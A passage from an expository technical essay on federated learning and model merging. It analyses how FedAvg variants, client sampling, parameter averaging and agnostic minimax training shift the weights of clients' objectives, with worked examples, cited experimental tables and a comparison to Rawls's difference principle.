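The sensitive client reaches its optimum after a few steps and then stops, while the tolerant one keeps moving. The sensitive client's effective weight falls from 0.5 at one step to 0.21 at five and 0.10 in the limit. At that limit, the result is the same as averaging two fully trained models once, and the clients' difference in sensitivity no longer affects it. A utilitarian who takes the losses at face value should object, because the total loss rises from 45 to 125. Anyone who suspects that the sensitive client merely reports its loss on a larger scale might welcome the change.

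With more than one parameter, the procedure can make every client worse off. Suppose the filter has two settings. One client wants both at 0 and has curvature 1 in the first setting and 9 in the second, while the other wants both at 10 and has the curvatures reversed. With one step per round, the settings settle at 9 and 1, so each client nearly gets the value it wants on the setting that matters more to it, and each has a loss of 45. With five steps per round, the settings are 7.1 and 2.9, and each client's loss is 63. This outcome is not Pareto optimal, so no choice of effective weights would produce it.

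*Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning* (Charles and Konečný, 2021) gives the general version for quadratic losses. Local training multiplies each client's gradient by a distortion matrix, which depends on the client's curvature, the step size and the number of steps. FedAvg is equivalent to ordinary gradient descent on a surrogate loss built from these distorted gradients. The surrogate has more even curvature than F, which makes it easier to minimise. In the example with one setting, a round of one step halves the distance to the resting point, a round of five steps removes 70% of it, and unlimited local training reaches the point in a single round. Charles and Konečný therefore describe drift as faster convergence to a less accurate point, which may be worthwhile when communication allows only a few rounds.

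Wang (2026), in *Faster to the Wrong Answer*, works out the exact terms of this bargain. Let μ and L be the smallest and largest curvatures, and let r be the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature that the surrogate may have, so that an r closer to 1 means faster convergence. For each unit of disagreement between the clients, the smallest worst-case error that any rule can guarantee is

(L − μr) / (2μL√r).

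Disagreement is the root-mean-square size of the clients' gradients at the minimum of F. In the example, those gradients are 9 and −9, so the disagreement is 9. With unlimited local training, r = 1 and the formula gives an error of 9 × 8/18 = 4, which equals the shift from x = 9 to x = 5. The result covers all rules that rescale every client's gradients by the same function of curvature. Ordinary local gradient descent attains the bound, so no rule of this kind has a smaller worst-case error at the same r.

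Smaller steps do help here. *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025) proves a bound on the error for quadratic losses that goes to zero with the step size when the number of steps is fixed. In the example, five steps with η = 0.01 bring x back to 8.85. But smaller steps made the distortion from unequal step counts worse, so tuning the step size cannot fix both problems.

### Holding clients back or correcting their direction

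FedProx, a common variant of FedAvg, adds to each client's loss a penalty of ½λ times the squared distance between the client's model and the server's, which keeps local copies close to their starting point. According to Wang and colleagues, the penalty makes each client's effective weight proportional to p_i[1 − (1 − ηλ)^(t_i)] when the local steps are small. With one pass in batches of 10 and ηλ = 0.5, C's weight returns almost to 0.10 and the filter to x = 1. But each round then makes as much progress as about 2 local steps, compared with 41.5 without the penalty.

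FedProx also reduces the distortion from curvature without removing it. If the tolerant and sensitive clients each minimise their penalised loss exactly, x is 6.4 for λ = 1 and 8.4 for λ = 10, compared with 5 for no penalty. It approaches 9 only as the clients' updates shrink to zero. Charles and Konečný found that, in their quadratic examples, FedAvg with different step sizes or step counts could match every combination of speed and accuracy that FedProx achieved. When they trained a network on handwritten characters with 50 local steps and tuned step sizes, the penalty made little difference. FedNova does not correct for curvature, since it is identical to FedAvg when all clients take the same number of steps.

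SCAFFOLD, the method of Karimireddy and colleagues, corrects the direction of each step instead. Client i keeps an estimate c_i of its own gradient, the server keeps an estimate c of the average gradient, and the local step becomes

x_i ← x_i − η(∇f_i(x_i) − c_i + c).

At x = 9, the tolerant client's gradient is 9 and the sensitive client's is −9, which average to zero. Once the estimates are accurate, the correction cancels each client's gradient, so both copies stay at 9 however many steps they take. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) describes the ideal correction in general as one that makes all clients converge to the same optimum.

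By this reasoning, unequal step counts should not matter either, because a client that stays still for ten steps also stays still for forty. In practice, the correction is imperfect because its estimates come from earlier rounds. Wang and colleagues write that SCAFFOLD can reduce the distortion from unequal counts but not eliminate it, and in a simulation a closely related method diverged when the counts varied at random. On CIFAR-10, however, SCAFFOLD's correction gave 74.72% accuracy both with and without FedNova's division by step counts. SCAFFOLD also doubles the communication and requires each client to store c_i between rounds, which is of little use to a phone that takes part only once.

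Pathak and Wainwright designed FedSplit for the same problem, and its fixed point is also the minimizer of the declared sum. At best, all these corrections produce the model that the stated weights imply, which in the original filter example means x = 1 and a loss of 40.5 for C.

*A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning* (Sun and Tao, 2026) proposes a general test for such methods. The test identifies the global operation that local training stands in for, such as a gradient step on F, and measures how far the combined result departs from it. It does not require clients to agree. At x = 1, the gradients of A, B and C are 1, 1 and −9, which cancel only after weighting, so a method that forced them to be equal could destroy the solution it was meant to preserve. Sun and Tao separate the departure into a random part, whose contribution shrinks with the step size, and a systematic part,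 which can persist. They also cite image-recognition experiments in which a smaller departure went with lower accuracy, so they ask for evidence that a correction improves the result that matters.

Their test exposes another distortion, caused by the clients' optimisers. Many popular optimisers divide a gradient by a measure of its recent size. If each client does this separately, clients with large gradients lose their extra influence. In the extreme case, every client moves by the same amount per step, whatever its gradient. At x = 1, A and B then push the filter down with a combined weight of 0.9, while C pushes it up with a weight of 0.1. The filter falls to 0, where C has no influence.

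### Whose updates reach the average

With many clients, the server averages only those that take part in a given round, and it usually rescales their weights to sum to one. Horvath and colleagues show that this changes the clients' average weights even if the server draws clients uniformly at random. Suppose three clients hold 1, 2 and 3 data points and the server draws two per round. The smallest client gets a weight of 1/3 when drawn with the middle one, 1/4 when drawn with the largest, and zero when absent, which averages to about 0.19. The other two average 0.36 and 0.45. The stated weights are 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50.

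This shift favours small clients, and drawing fewer clients strengthens it. If the server draws only one client per round, that client always has a weight of one, so on average all clients count equally whatever their size. Making a fixed number of passes over local data favours large clients, because they take more steps. When the steps are small, the two effects together give the three clients effective weights of about 0.09, 0.32 and 0.60, so sampling offsets only part of the largest client's advantage.

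A server can remove the sampling bias by drawing clients with probabilities equal to their stated weights p_i and taking a plain average. It can also draw clients uniformly and divide each stated weight by the client's chance of selection, without rescaling the results to sum to one. Fraboni and colleagues show that their convergence guarantee can fail for the second method when there are many clients with very different amounts of data. They recommend the first method as the default, unless all clients have the same amount of data.

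Drawing a client does not ensure that its update arrives. Weng and colleagues analyse a server that draws clients with probability p_i and loses client i's upload with probability q_i. If the server divides the sum of the updates it receives by the number of clients it drew, the effective weights are proportional to

p_i(1 − q_i)t_i.

If C's uploads fail half the time and the others' never do, the filter settles at 0.53 with equal step counts and at 0.12 with one pass per round. FedNova corrects for the step count t_i but not for the failure rate q_i. Weng and colleagues propose FedACS, in which the server draws clients with probabilities proportional to p_i/[(1 − q_i)t_i]. In the one-pass case, the server would draw C half the time, which brings C's effective weight back to 0.10.

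In tests with 20 clients whose step counts and failure rates varied over time, FedACS was more accurate than all six alternatives on three image datasets, by 7% to 11% on CIFAR-10. It reached 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 100 rounds, compared with 143 for FedAvg and 161 for FedNova. A sampling method that ignored both failures and step counts needed only 80, so a distorted objective did not prevent fast early progress. FedACS relies on small steps, so differences in curvature can still distort its result when local training is long.

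Such corrections need a server that can choose its clients and knows how often each one fails. Charles and Konečný (2020), in *On the Outsized Importance of Learning Rates in Local Update Methods*, explain that this is often impossible with phones. Phones join when they are eligible, so the server cannot choose them, and it cannot recognise a phone that returns. They cite a Google keyboard model trained for 3,000 rounds with up to 500 phones in each. At most 1.5 million phones could have taken part, while the app had more than a billion installations. Developers then evaluate such models on the phones that are eligible at the time, so someone whose phone rarely qualifies is likely to be missing from both training and testing.

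## Is averaging parameters the same as compromising between objectives?

When clients train to convergence before the server averages their models, the procedure can end after a single round. Practitioners often combine large models this way, by fine-tuning separate copies of one pre-trained model for different tasks and then averaging the copies' parameters, which they call model merging. An equal average of two copies has parameters halfway between theirs, but its behaviour isn't necessarily halfway between theirs. It also usually differs from the model that training on the combined objective would give.

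Tao, Mason and colleagues (2024), in *Task Arithmetic Through The Lens Of One-Shot Federated Learning*, show that task arithmetic, a popular merging method, is federated averaging with one round. Let x_0 be the pre-trained parameters and x_i the parameters after fine-tuning on task i. The difference τ_i = x_i − x_0 is the task vector, and the merged model is

x = x_0 + λ(τ_1 + … + τ_m).

When λ = 1/m, this is the plain average of the m models. For any other λ, the server multiplies the average movement by λm.

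With a single round, the clients cannot adjust their models after averaging. For convex losses, Tao and colleagues bound how far the merged model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. One term in the bound is HB², where H is the largest curvature and B is the distance from the starting model to the joint optimum. Over R rounds this term would shrink to HB²/R, but with one round it stays at HB² however long the clients train. Another term that longer training does not remove grows with both B and the clients' disagreement at the joint optimum, so starting from a pre-trained model close to that optimum limits the effect of disagreement.

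### When the average is worse than either model

Even two clients that agree perfectly can produce a bad average, because a neural network's output is not linear in its parameters. Suppose a network has two hidden units. Each multiplies the input by its own parameter and outputs the product, or zero if the product is negative, and the network adds the two outputs. With parameters (1, −1), the network computes the absolute value of its input, because one unit handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. With parameters (−1, 1), the units swap roles and the network computes the same function. Averaging the two pairs of parameters gives (0, 0), and with those the network outputs zero for every input.

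Researchers call the rise in loss along the straight line between two models a loss barrier. *Model Merging* (2026) describes experiments by Frankle and colleagues, who trained pairs of networks from the same parameters but with the data in different random orders. For standard vision models, there was no barrier between the two trained networks if they had shared the early part of their training. For large models, pre-training serves as this shared early part. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a shared pre-trained start the most important condition for merging, since fine-tuning usually moves the parameters too little to leave the low-loss region around it. If models don't share a start, it may be possible to rearrange their parameters without changing what they compute, as in the example above of swapping two units. Li (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity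 and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, almost eliminated the barrier between medium-sized language models this way.

An experiment in *LEMUR* (2026) illustrates what a barrier does to a compromise. Two simulated teachers judged how a robot cheetah ran. Both cared about the same two components of reward, but one weighted them 0.6 and 0.4 and the other 0.4 and 0.6. The experimenters trained one policy per teacher from the same initial parameters and then averaged the two in different proportions:

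| Share of the second teacher's policy | Return for the first teacher | Return for the second teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,332 | 1,485 |
| 50% | 820 | 498 |
| 80% | 2,428 | 1,548 |

Both teachers would prefer either of the unequally weighted averages to the equal one. The best policy from training on both rewards together was also a better compromise than the equal average. It scored 4,886 on an index that gives two-thirds of the weight to the worse-off teacher, while the equal average would score about 605.

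Infrequent averaging does much less harm to large pre-trained models. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Federated Fine-Tuning*, compared one round of averaging with three, keeping the total number of local steps the same. Ten clients, each with a random part of an instruction-following dataset, fine-tuned a small set of added parameters in Llama-13b, a language model with 13 billion parameters. Accuracy on a set of science questions was 58.1% with one round and 55.7% with three. By contrast, with a small image model they cite, one round was 20 points worse than five. They attribute the difference to large models' smoother losses, smaller updates and fewer training steps, which mean that each client's gradient changes little between rounds.

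This result is better evidence about barriers than about conflict, because a random split gives every client similar data. The fine-tuning also changed some abilities very little. On a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 46.2% before fine-tuning, 47.9% after one round and 46.8% after three. When the clients adjusted all the parameters, which moves the model further, three rounds were better than one on both tests.

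### Averaging parameters multiplies probabilities

In softmax regression, a model with no hidden layer, one can calculate exactly what the average does. The model computes a score z(y) for each answer y as a linear function of the input, and gives y a probability proportional to exp z(y). Averaging the parameters with weights p_i averages the scores, so the merged probability of y is proportional to

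exp(p_1 z_1(y) + … + p_m z_m(y)), which is proportional to P_1(y)^{p_1} × … × P_m(y)^{p_m},

where P_i(y) is client i's probability. This weighted geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, is the logarithmic pool. The ordinary weighted average of the probabilities is the linear pool.

Suppose two clients with equal weights give the first of two possible answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50. Their odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 1. The geometric mean of the odds is about 9.95 to 1, so the merged model gives the first answer a probability of 0.91. The linear pool gives 0.745.

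Training on the sum of losses leads instead to the linear pool, just as it made the model's predicted probabilities equal the clients' weights when two clients labelled the same input differently. If both clients see this input equally often, a flexible enough model would therefore end up predicting 0.745 under federated averaging with one local step per round, but 0.91 if the server averages once after full training. This gap is an example of the curvature effect of long local training, since the logarithmic loss is flatter around a confident client's optimum.

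The two pools differ most when one client gives an answer a probability near zero. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one forecaster gives an outcome a probability of 0.001 and the other gives it 0.5. The logarithmic pool gives about 0.03, whereas the linear pool gives 0.25. Even a client with a small weight can veto an answer under the logarithmic pool if it is confident enough. Suppose clients A and B, with a combined weight of 0.9, each give an answer a probability of 0.5. Client C, with a weight of 0.1, can lower the merged probability to 0.20 by giving the answer a probability of 10⁻⁶, and to 0.01 by giving it 10⁻²⁰. Under the linear pool, C cannot lower it below 0.45.

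That might protect C from an answer it considers dangerous, but the same mechanism can suppress the answer C prefers. If C gives its favourite answer 99% and the other clients give it 0.01%, the linear pool keeps it at 9.9% and the logarithmic pool reduces it to 0.04%. A client may also rule out an answer it has no objection to, simply because the answer never occurs in its data and its probability keeps falling as training continues. In the benchmarks where most clients hold images of only two digits, many of these vetoes would come from missing data.

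Both pools have principled arguments in their favor. According to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), when there are more than two outcomes, only the linear pool both respects unanimity and makes the pooled probability of an event depend solely on the members' probabilities for that event. The logarithmic pool also respects unanimity, and it gives the same result whether members update on new shared evidence before or after pooling. This second property is attractive when clients are estimating the same fact, but it is less clear why it should matter when their objectives differ.

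For networks with hidden layers, averaging parameters only approximates the logarithmic pool. *Maxout Networks* (2013) explains this in its discussion of dropout, a training method that treats one network as a collection of many smaller ones. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) reports that the approximation seems to work especially well when the units are piecewise linear. But the smaller networks in dropout share their parameters, so the finding is more relevant to closely related copies of a model than to networks trained separately.

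### Can every member gain from a pool?

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, compare how the pools affect their members. They treat an agent as a probability distribution P_i over outcomes and take log P_i(o) as its utility from outcome o, because language models are trained to maximise log-probability. An agent gains from joining a group if its expected utility is higher under the group's distribution P than under its own. They prove that whenever the linear pool makes one member better off, it makes another worse off, while the logarithmic pool can make every member strictly better off if there are at least three outcomes.

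In a small example, two agents each give a shared option a probability of 70%, their own favourite among the other two options 29.9%, and the other agent's favourite 0.1%. The logarithmic pool nearly eliminates both favourites and gives the shared option 95.3%, whereas the linear pool leaves it at 70%. Each agent's expected utility is −0.62 under its own distribution, −0.53 under the logarithmic pool and −1.47 under the linear pool.

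The result for linear pools follows from an identity that Lee and colleagues derive for agent i's gain:

Δ_i = H(P_i) − H(P) − KL(P‖P_i).

Here H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is positive whenever the two distributions differ. A linear pool is at least as spread out as its members are on average, so unless all members agree, the weighted sum of the gains is negative and at least one member must lose. Lee and colleagues compare the linear pool to a random dictatorship, in which one randomly drawn member decides, possibly leaving the others much worse off.

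With only two outcomes, as when a filter must either block or allow a post, the logarithmic pool fails as well. If both agents favour the same outcome, the pool gives it a lower probability than the more confident agent does, so that agent loses. If they favour different outcomes, the pool gives each agent's preferred outcome a lower probability than that agent does, so both lose. Even with more outcomes, for some groups no positive weights let every member gain.

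However, this comparison makes it easy for an agent to gain. In the example, each agent's own distribution includes options it likes less than the shared one. If it always chose the shared option, its utility would be −0.36, which is higher than under the pool. No pool can exceed that benchmark, because an agent's expected utility is highest when its most probable outcome is certain. The gains under the logarithmic pool therefore come from making the choice less random, which an agent could do alone. The theory also treats a model's predictions as its preferences, which is questionable when a client assigns an answer low probability because it has rarely seen that answer.

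Lee and colleagues prove that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of the agent's own subagents loses. By analogy, a client that represents many people, such as a hospital, could be better off with a merged model even though some of those people are worse off.

### Merging models tuned on different rewards

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of merging as a compromise between objectives in *Rewarded soups*. They used reinforcement learning to fine-tune copies of LLaMA-7b, an early language model, each with a different reward. For news summaries, one reward model favoured completeness and the other factual accuracy. They then averaged the two copies' parameters in varying proportions and compared the results with models trained directly on weighted sums of the rewards.

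Rame and colleagues' first working hypothesis was that each reward for the averaged model is at least the average of that reward for the separate models. This means merging should do at least as well as a random dictatorship, which picks one of the models for each request and achieves exactly that average. The results supported the hypothesis. They also compared merging with direct training by measuring how far each method's range of trade-offs fell short of an ideal point, so lower scores are better. Merging scored 0.367 and direct training 0.340 on news summaries, while on summaries of Reddit posts they scored 1.176 and 1.186. Merging thus came close with only two training runs, whereas direct training needs a new run for each trade-off. Merging also lets whoever deploys the model choose the weights afterwards. But in most of their other text experiments, all the reward models measured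 whether an answer was adequate, so the conflict may have been mild.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show how merging can miss the best compromise even without a loss barrier. Let a model have two parameters, u and v, and let the rewards be

r_1 = −(u − 1)² − (v − 1)² and r_2 = −(u − 3)² − 4(v + 1)².

The separate optima are (1, 1) and (3, −1). Averaging them gives a merged model at (2, 0), where the rewards are −2 and −5. Training on the equally weighted sum would give (2, −0.6), which raises the average reward from −3.5 to −2.6. As with the two-setting filter, the merged model is not Pareto optimal, because (1.6, −0.26) gives higher rewards for both objectives, about −1.95 and −4.15.

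The remedy that Xie and colleagues propose is to train each copy on a mixture of rewards in which one predominates. With mixtures of 60% and 40%, the average in this example moves to (2, −0.58), almost exactly the best compromise. They tested the method on Llama-2 7B and measured the area covered by each method's trade-offs, so that higher scores are better:

| Competing rewards | Rewarded soups | Averaging output scores | Bone Soup |
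|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Helpful and humorous | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Faithful and preferred summaries | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |

The middle method runs the separately tuned models side by side and averages their scores for the next word, which is a logarithmic pool. Its results are close to those of averaging the parameters, as expected if the models stay close to one another. Xie and colleagues also push Bone Soup's merged model further from its starting point, by an amount they tune on validation data, so its advantage does not come only from the mixed rewards.

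*Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) similarly finds that, in supervised fine-tuning of models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, copies trained on a single objective drift too far apart, and that training on biased mixtures keeps them compatible. The effect of merging also depends on the training method. In *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026), merging reduced the instruction-following scores of supervised models by 18% to 36%, while the change for models trained by reinforcement learning ranged from a 4.6% loss to a slight gain.

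Joint training is not always better in practice, even though it targets the declared objective. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a corporate language model whose developers chose merging because joint reinforcement learning required a fragile search for the right balance of tasks, to be repeated for every new capability. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no significant difference between the two, but all the trained models completed only 12% to 16% of the test tasks, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. Both studies combined different skills, which don't necessarily conflict the way two opinions about the same answer do.

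### Longer updates count for more

Unequal training shifts the effective weights in a single average, too. To examine this, Tao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images to text, separately on eight image datasets. They chose the learning rate and number of steps for each dataset by validation. The model for recognising house numbers had a learning rate ten times that of the others and a much longer task vector.

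They merged the models in all 247 possible combinations of two or more. The table gives results for all eight together, as a percentage of the accuracy that each separately tuned model had on its own dataset:

| Method | Average over eight datasets | House numbers | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain task arithmetic | 67.3 | 78.6 | 41.0 |
| FedNova's correction | 69.6 | 77.7 | 61.5 |
| Shortening the longest task vectors | 74.8 | 58.5 | 73.9 |
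| Same learning rate and steps for all | 77.3 | 80.3 | 69.5 |

Shortening the longest vectors transferred influence from house numbers to traffic signs. The bargaining rule in *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) goes further by dividing each update by its length when the updates are at right angles. But in Tao and colleagues' experiment, training every model the same way improved both tasks over plain task arithmetic. Much of the apparent trade-off between the tasks therefore came from the training settings rather than from conflict between them.

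An update's length does not fully explain its effect on a merged model. Tao and colleagues also merged versions of Llama2-13B tuned for code, mathematics and following instructions, whose task vectors had lengths of 5, 53 and 143 respectively. The merger of the code and mathematics models solved only 1.2% of the problems in a programming test, as if the mathematics model had outweighed the code model. But the merger of the code and instruction models solved 32.3%, although the instruction model's task vector was nearly three times as long as the mathematics model's.

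## What happens when the worst-off client decides?

Even if training reaches the minimum of the declared sum, the content filter settles at x = 1 and leaves C with a loss of 40.5. Agnostic federated learning, which Mohri and colleagues proposed in 2019, minimises the highest client loss instead. At x = 5, all three organisations have a loss of 12.5. A lower setting would raise C's loss and a higher one would raise A's and B's, so x = 5 is the egalitarian choice.

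Mohri and colleagues reached this rule mainly because, as in their phone example, the mixture of clients' data may be different once the model is in use. If λ_i is client i's unknown share of that future mixture, they choose the model that minimises

max over λ in Λ of λ_1 f_1(x) + … + λ_m f_m(x),

where Λ is the set of mixtures they want to guard against. In their experiments, Λ is the full simplex, which contains every set of non-negative weights that sum to one. The weighted loss is linear in λ, so it is highest when all the weight is on the client with the highest loss, as *A Unified Framework for Fair and Personalized Decentralized Learning under Communication Constraints* (2026) also notes. Guarding against every mixture therefore amounts to minimising the highest client loss.

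### A game over the weights

To find this model, Mohri and colleagues set up a game. A learner adjusts the model to lower the weighted loss, while an adversary adjusts the weights to raise it. At each step, the two updates are

x ← x − γ_x(λ_1 ∇f_1(x) + … + λ_m ∇f_m(x)),

λ_i ← λ_i + γ_λ f_i(x), followed by a projection of λ onto Λ.

The learner updates the model by one-step federated averaging, using the adversary's weights instead of the stated ones. The adversary adds most to the weight of the client with the highest loss, and the projection then moves λ to the nearest point in Λ so that the weights again sum to one. Suppose the filter starts at x = 1 with weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and γ_λ = 0.01. After one update the weights are about 0.32, 0.32 and 0.37. The learner's next gradient is −2.67, so the filter moves up towards C. The output is the average of x over all T steps. For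 convex losses, the highest client loss at this average exceeds the lowest achievable highest loss by at most a constant divided by √T, in expectation.

Convexity also means that the order of play makes no difference. If the adversary commits first and gives C a weight of c, the learner's best reply is x = 10c, which leaves a weighted loss of 50c(1 − c). The adversary maximises this by choosing c = 0.5, which gives 12.5, the same as the highest loss at x = 5. The egalitarian model is therefore also the utilitarian choice under the adversary's weights, because it minimises a weighted sum in which C has half the weight and A and B share the rest.

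These weights depend on what the clients want, not on the number of clients or the amount of data, so the filter stays at 5 if A and B merge, if C registers its regional offices or if C copies its data. This protects against the manipulations that worked under data-size or equal weights. But it also gives a large majority no extra weight. If 1,000 organisations wanted 0 and one wanted 10, the filter would still settle at 5, with a total loss of about 12,500. Minimising the equally weighted sum would reduce the total to about 50.

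Only clients that tie for the highest loss can have a positive weight in the final sum. A fourth organisation that wanted x = 3 would have a loss of 2 at x = 5, so its weight would be zero.

Neural networks don't have convex losses, so neither the convergence guarantee nor the equivalence with a weighted sum holds for them. Mohri and colleagues nevertheless tried the method on a neural language model.

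### A gap that more data cannot close

Mohri and colleagues prove that the pooled model can be worse for some client than the agnostic one even with unlimited data. Their example has a single input and two possible labels, 0 and 1. Client 1 always uses label 1, and client 2 uses each label half the time. With equal amounts of data, three-quarters of the pooled labels are 1, so the model with the lowest average logarithmic loss gives label 1 a probability of ¾. The clients' losses are then

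client 1: log(4/3) ≈ 0.29,

client 2: ½ log 4 + ½ log(4/3) = log(4/√3) ≈ 0.84.

If the model gives label 1 a probability of ½ instead of ¾, both clients' losses are log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). Any other probability raises client 2's loss, so this is the minimax model. The highest loss is log(2/√3), or about 0.14 nats, lower than it was at ¾. Training on more samples would not achieve this reduction, because the estimate would stay at ¾.

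The proof shows that the two rules differ, but its example makes a weak case for the egalitarian rule. That rule raises client 1's loss by 0.41 to lower client 2's by 0.14, and it leaves client 1, whose label is perfectly predictable, with a model that does no better than chance. Client 2 has the higher loss because its labels are random, a disadvantage no model can remove.

### A guarantee as good as the smallest sample

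With finite data, a client's measured loss may understate its true loss. Mohri and colleagues bound the difference for all mixtures in Λ at once. For losses between 0 and M, one term of the bound is

M √(s(λ) log(K/δ) / 2N), with s(λ) = N(λ_1²/n_1 + … + λ_m²/n_m).

Here δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails, and K is the number of mixtures needed to approximate all those in Λ. The skewness of Λ is the largest value of s(λ) over the mixtures in Λ. The sum s(λ) also gave the variance of a merged estimate when all clients wanted the same setting, and N/s(λ) can be read as an effective sample size.

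If the adversary puts all the weight on client k, the skewness s is N/n_k and the effective sample is that client's n_k data points. For the full simplex, the smallest client's sample size therefore limits the guarantee. One experiment used the Adult census dataset, which has 32,561 training records, 413 of them for people with doctorates. With doctorate holders as one of two groups, the skewness is about 79, and this term of the bound is nearly nine times as large as for pooled training.

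### What the worst-off groups gained

Mohri and colleagues tested the rule on three datasets, treating two or three groups in each as the clients. On Adult, they trained a simple linear classifier to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes, they used three similar garments and made each one a group. For the third dataset, they combined film dialogue with written documents and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, where lower is better.

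| Test | Group | Pooled training | Agnostic training | Trained on the group alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, accuracy (%) | Doctorate | 69.6 | 71.5 | 73.6 |
| | No doctorate | 82.2 | 80.2 | 82.3 |
| | All | 82.1 | 80.1 | – |
| Fashion-MNIST, accuracy (%) | Shirt | 71.2 | 74.5 | – |
| | Pullover | 87.8 | 87.6 | – |
| | T-shirt or top | 86.2 | 84.9 | – |
| | All | 81.8 | 82.3 | – |
| Language, perplexity | Documents | 97.0 | 86.3 | 84.0 |
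| | Conversation | 62.5 | 78.5 | 61.0 |
| | All | 68.2 | 80.0 | – |

The worst-off group gained in every test, but the effect on the other groups varied. On Adult, accuracy rose by 1.9 percentage points for doctorate holders and fell by 2.0 for everyone else. Doctorate holders are only 1.3% of the records, so among 10,000 similar people the agnostic model would classify about 2 more doctorate holders correctly and about 200 more of the others wrongly. In the language test, the loss per word fell by 0.12 nats for documents and rose by 0.23 for conversation.

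Overall accuracy improved only on Fashion-MNIST, by half a point. The conflict there is only apparent, so helping the worst-off group need not harm the others much. The shirt results varied widely, with a reported spread of 6 to 8 points over 50 runs.

In the other two tests, every group would have done better with a model trained on its own data than with the agnostic model. A model trained on only the 413 doctorate records reached 73.6% accuracy. Equalising the groups' losses does not ensure that any of them benefits from sharing a model.

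Mohri and colleagues also propose applying the rule to protected categories such as gender, and call this good-intent fairness. They note that it can correct bias in the training procedure but not in the data. If the records contain salaries that discriminate against women, a model that meets the criterion may reproduce those salaries equally well for both sexes.

### The difference principle and leximin

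The rule resembles the difference principle of the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that social and economic inequalities should be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. His argument also starts from ignorance. He thought that people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own position in it would follow the maximin rule, which compares arrangements by their worst outcomes.

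Rawls defended maximin only for situations in which the chooser has little basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. The operator of a keyboard model meets none of these conditions, because it knows something about its users, they value gains in accuracy above the minimum, and a few more wrong suggestions are tolerable. The case for maximin is stronger for a diagnostic model that might fail completely at one hospital. Harsanyi objected in 1975 that anyone who followed maximin consistently could never cross a street, because a car might hit them.

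The difference principle is also narrower than a rule about client losses. It concerns what Rawls called primary goods, such as income and wealth, which people need whatever their aims, whereas a client's loss measures how far the model is from what that client wants. The principle ranks below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and it applies to a society's main institutions. In a 1974 essay, Rawls wrote that the maximin criterion was not meant for small-scale situations, such as how a doctor should treat patients. Agnostic federated learning therefore has the same form as his principle, but most of his reasons for the principle do not apply to it.

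Maximin also leaves some choices open. Suppose the filter has a second setting, y, that affects only a fourth client, D, whose loss is ½(y − 3)². A, B and C still have losses of 12.5 at x = 5, so the highest loss stays at 12.5 for any y from −2 to 8. Once the adversary gives D a weight of zero, the learner has no gradient for y and may leave it anywhere in that range. Minimising the highest loss therefore does not by itself protect the other clients' performance, although Mohri and colleagues write that their rule does not degrade other groups' performance so long as this does not affect the worst-off group.

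Leximin, which Sen proposed in 1970, closes this gap. It compares options by their worst-off client, then by the second worst-off if the worst-off are tied, and so on. It gives y = 3, and its result is always Pareto optimal. Rawls stated the same rule as the lexical difference principle but expected it to matter little in practice, because when the better-off could gain a great deal, there would be some way to benefit the worst-off too. Taxes can do this with income, but a shared model cannot convert a lower loss for D into a lower loss for C. The tie-breaking rule therefore matters more here than Rawls thought it did for societies.

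### When one client's errors count for half

Errors in the worst-off client's data also influence the merged model. If faulty records made C appear to want x = 14 when it really wants 10, the egalitarian filter would move from 5 to 7, compared with 1 to 1.4 under data-size weights. A client with sufficiently bad data can always have the highest loss, which leads the adversary to put more weight on it whatever it really wants.

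Even ordinary sampling noise causes problems near the solution. *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026) points out that when several clients have similar worst-case losses, random errors strongly affect the direction of training. The egalitarian rule tends to produce such ties. At x = 5 all three organisations have the same loss, so a small error decides which of them appears worst off.

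One reply is to apply the rule to groups of clients. Rawls similarly defined the least advantaged as a broad group, such as people with less than half the median income, rather than as the unluckiest individual. Mohri and colleagues recommend groups, or domains, that are fairly homogeneous and have plenty of data, such as users with the same native language. Ro, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging*, develop this approach for phones, which typically hold only a few hundred examples each. If every client's data are a mixture of the domains' data, no client's expected loss can exceed that of the worst domain, so a guarantee for a few large domains also covers millions of phones.

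Their algorithm, AgnosticFedAvg, keeps the local training of FedAvg. Each phone also reports its loss and number of examples in each domain, encrypted so that the server sees only totals. The server averages the phones' models with weights that reflect the current domain weights, and then updates those by

λ_i ← λ_i exp(γL_i) / (λ_1 exp(γL_1) + … + λ_p exp(γL_p)),

where L_i is the average loss in domain i and p is the number of domains. Ro and colleagues first checked the method on a problem much like the filter, in which the best point on a line is the one whose greatest squared distance from any of five group centres is smallest. It reached the right answer within 1,000 rounds. The results on real data were less clear:

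| Test | Domain | FedAvg | AgnosticFedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow forum, perplexity | Answers | 53.1 | 51.9 |
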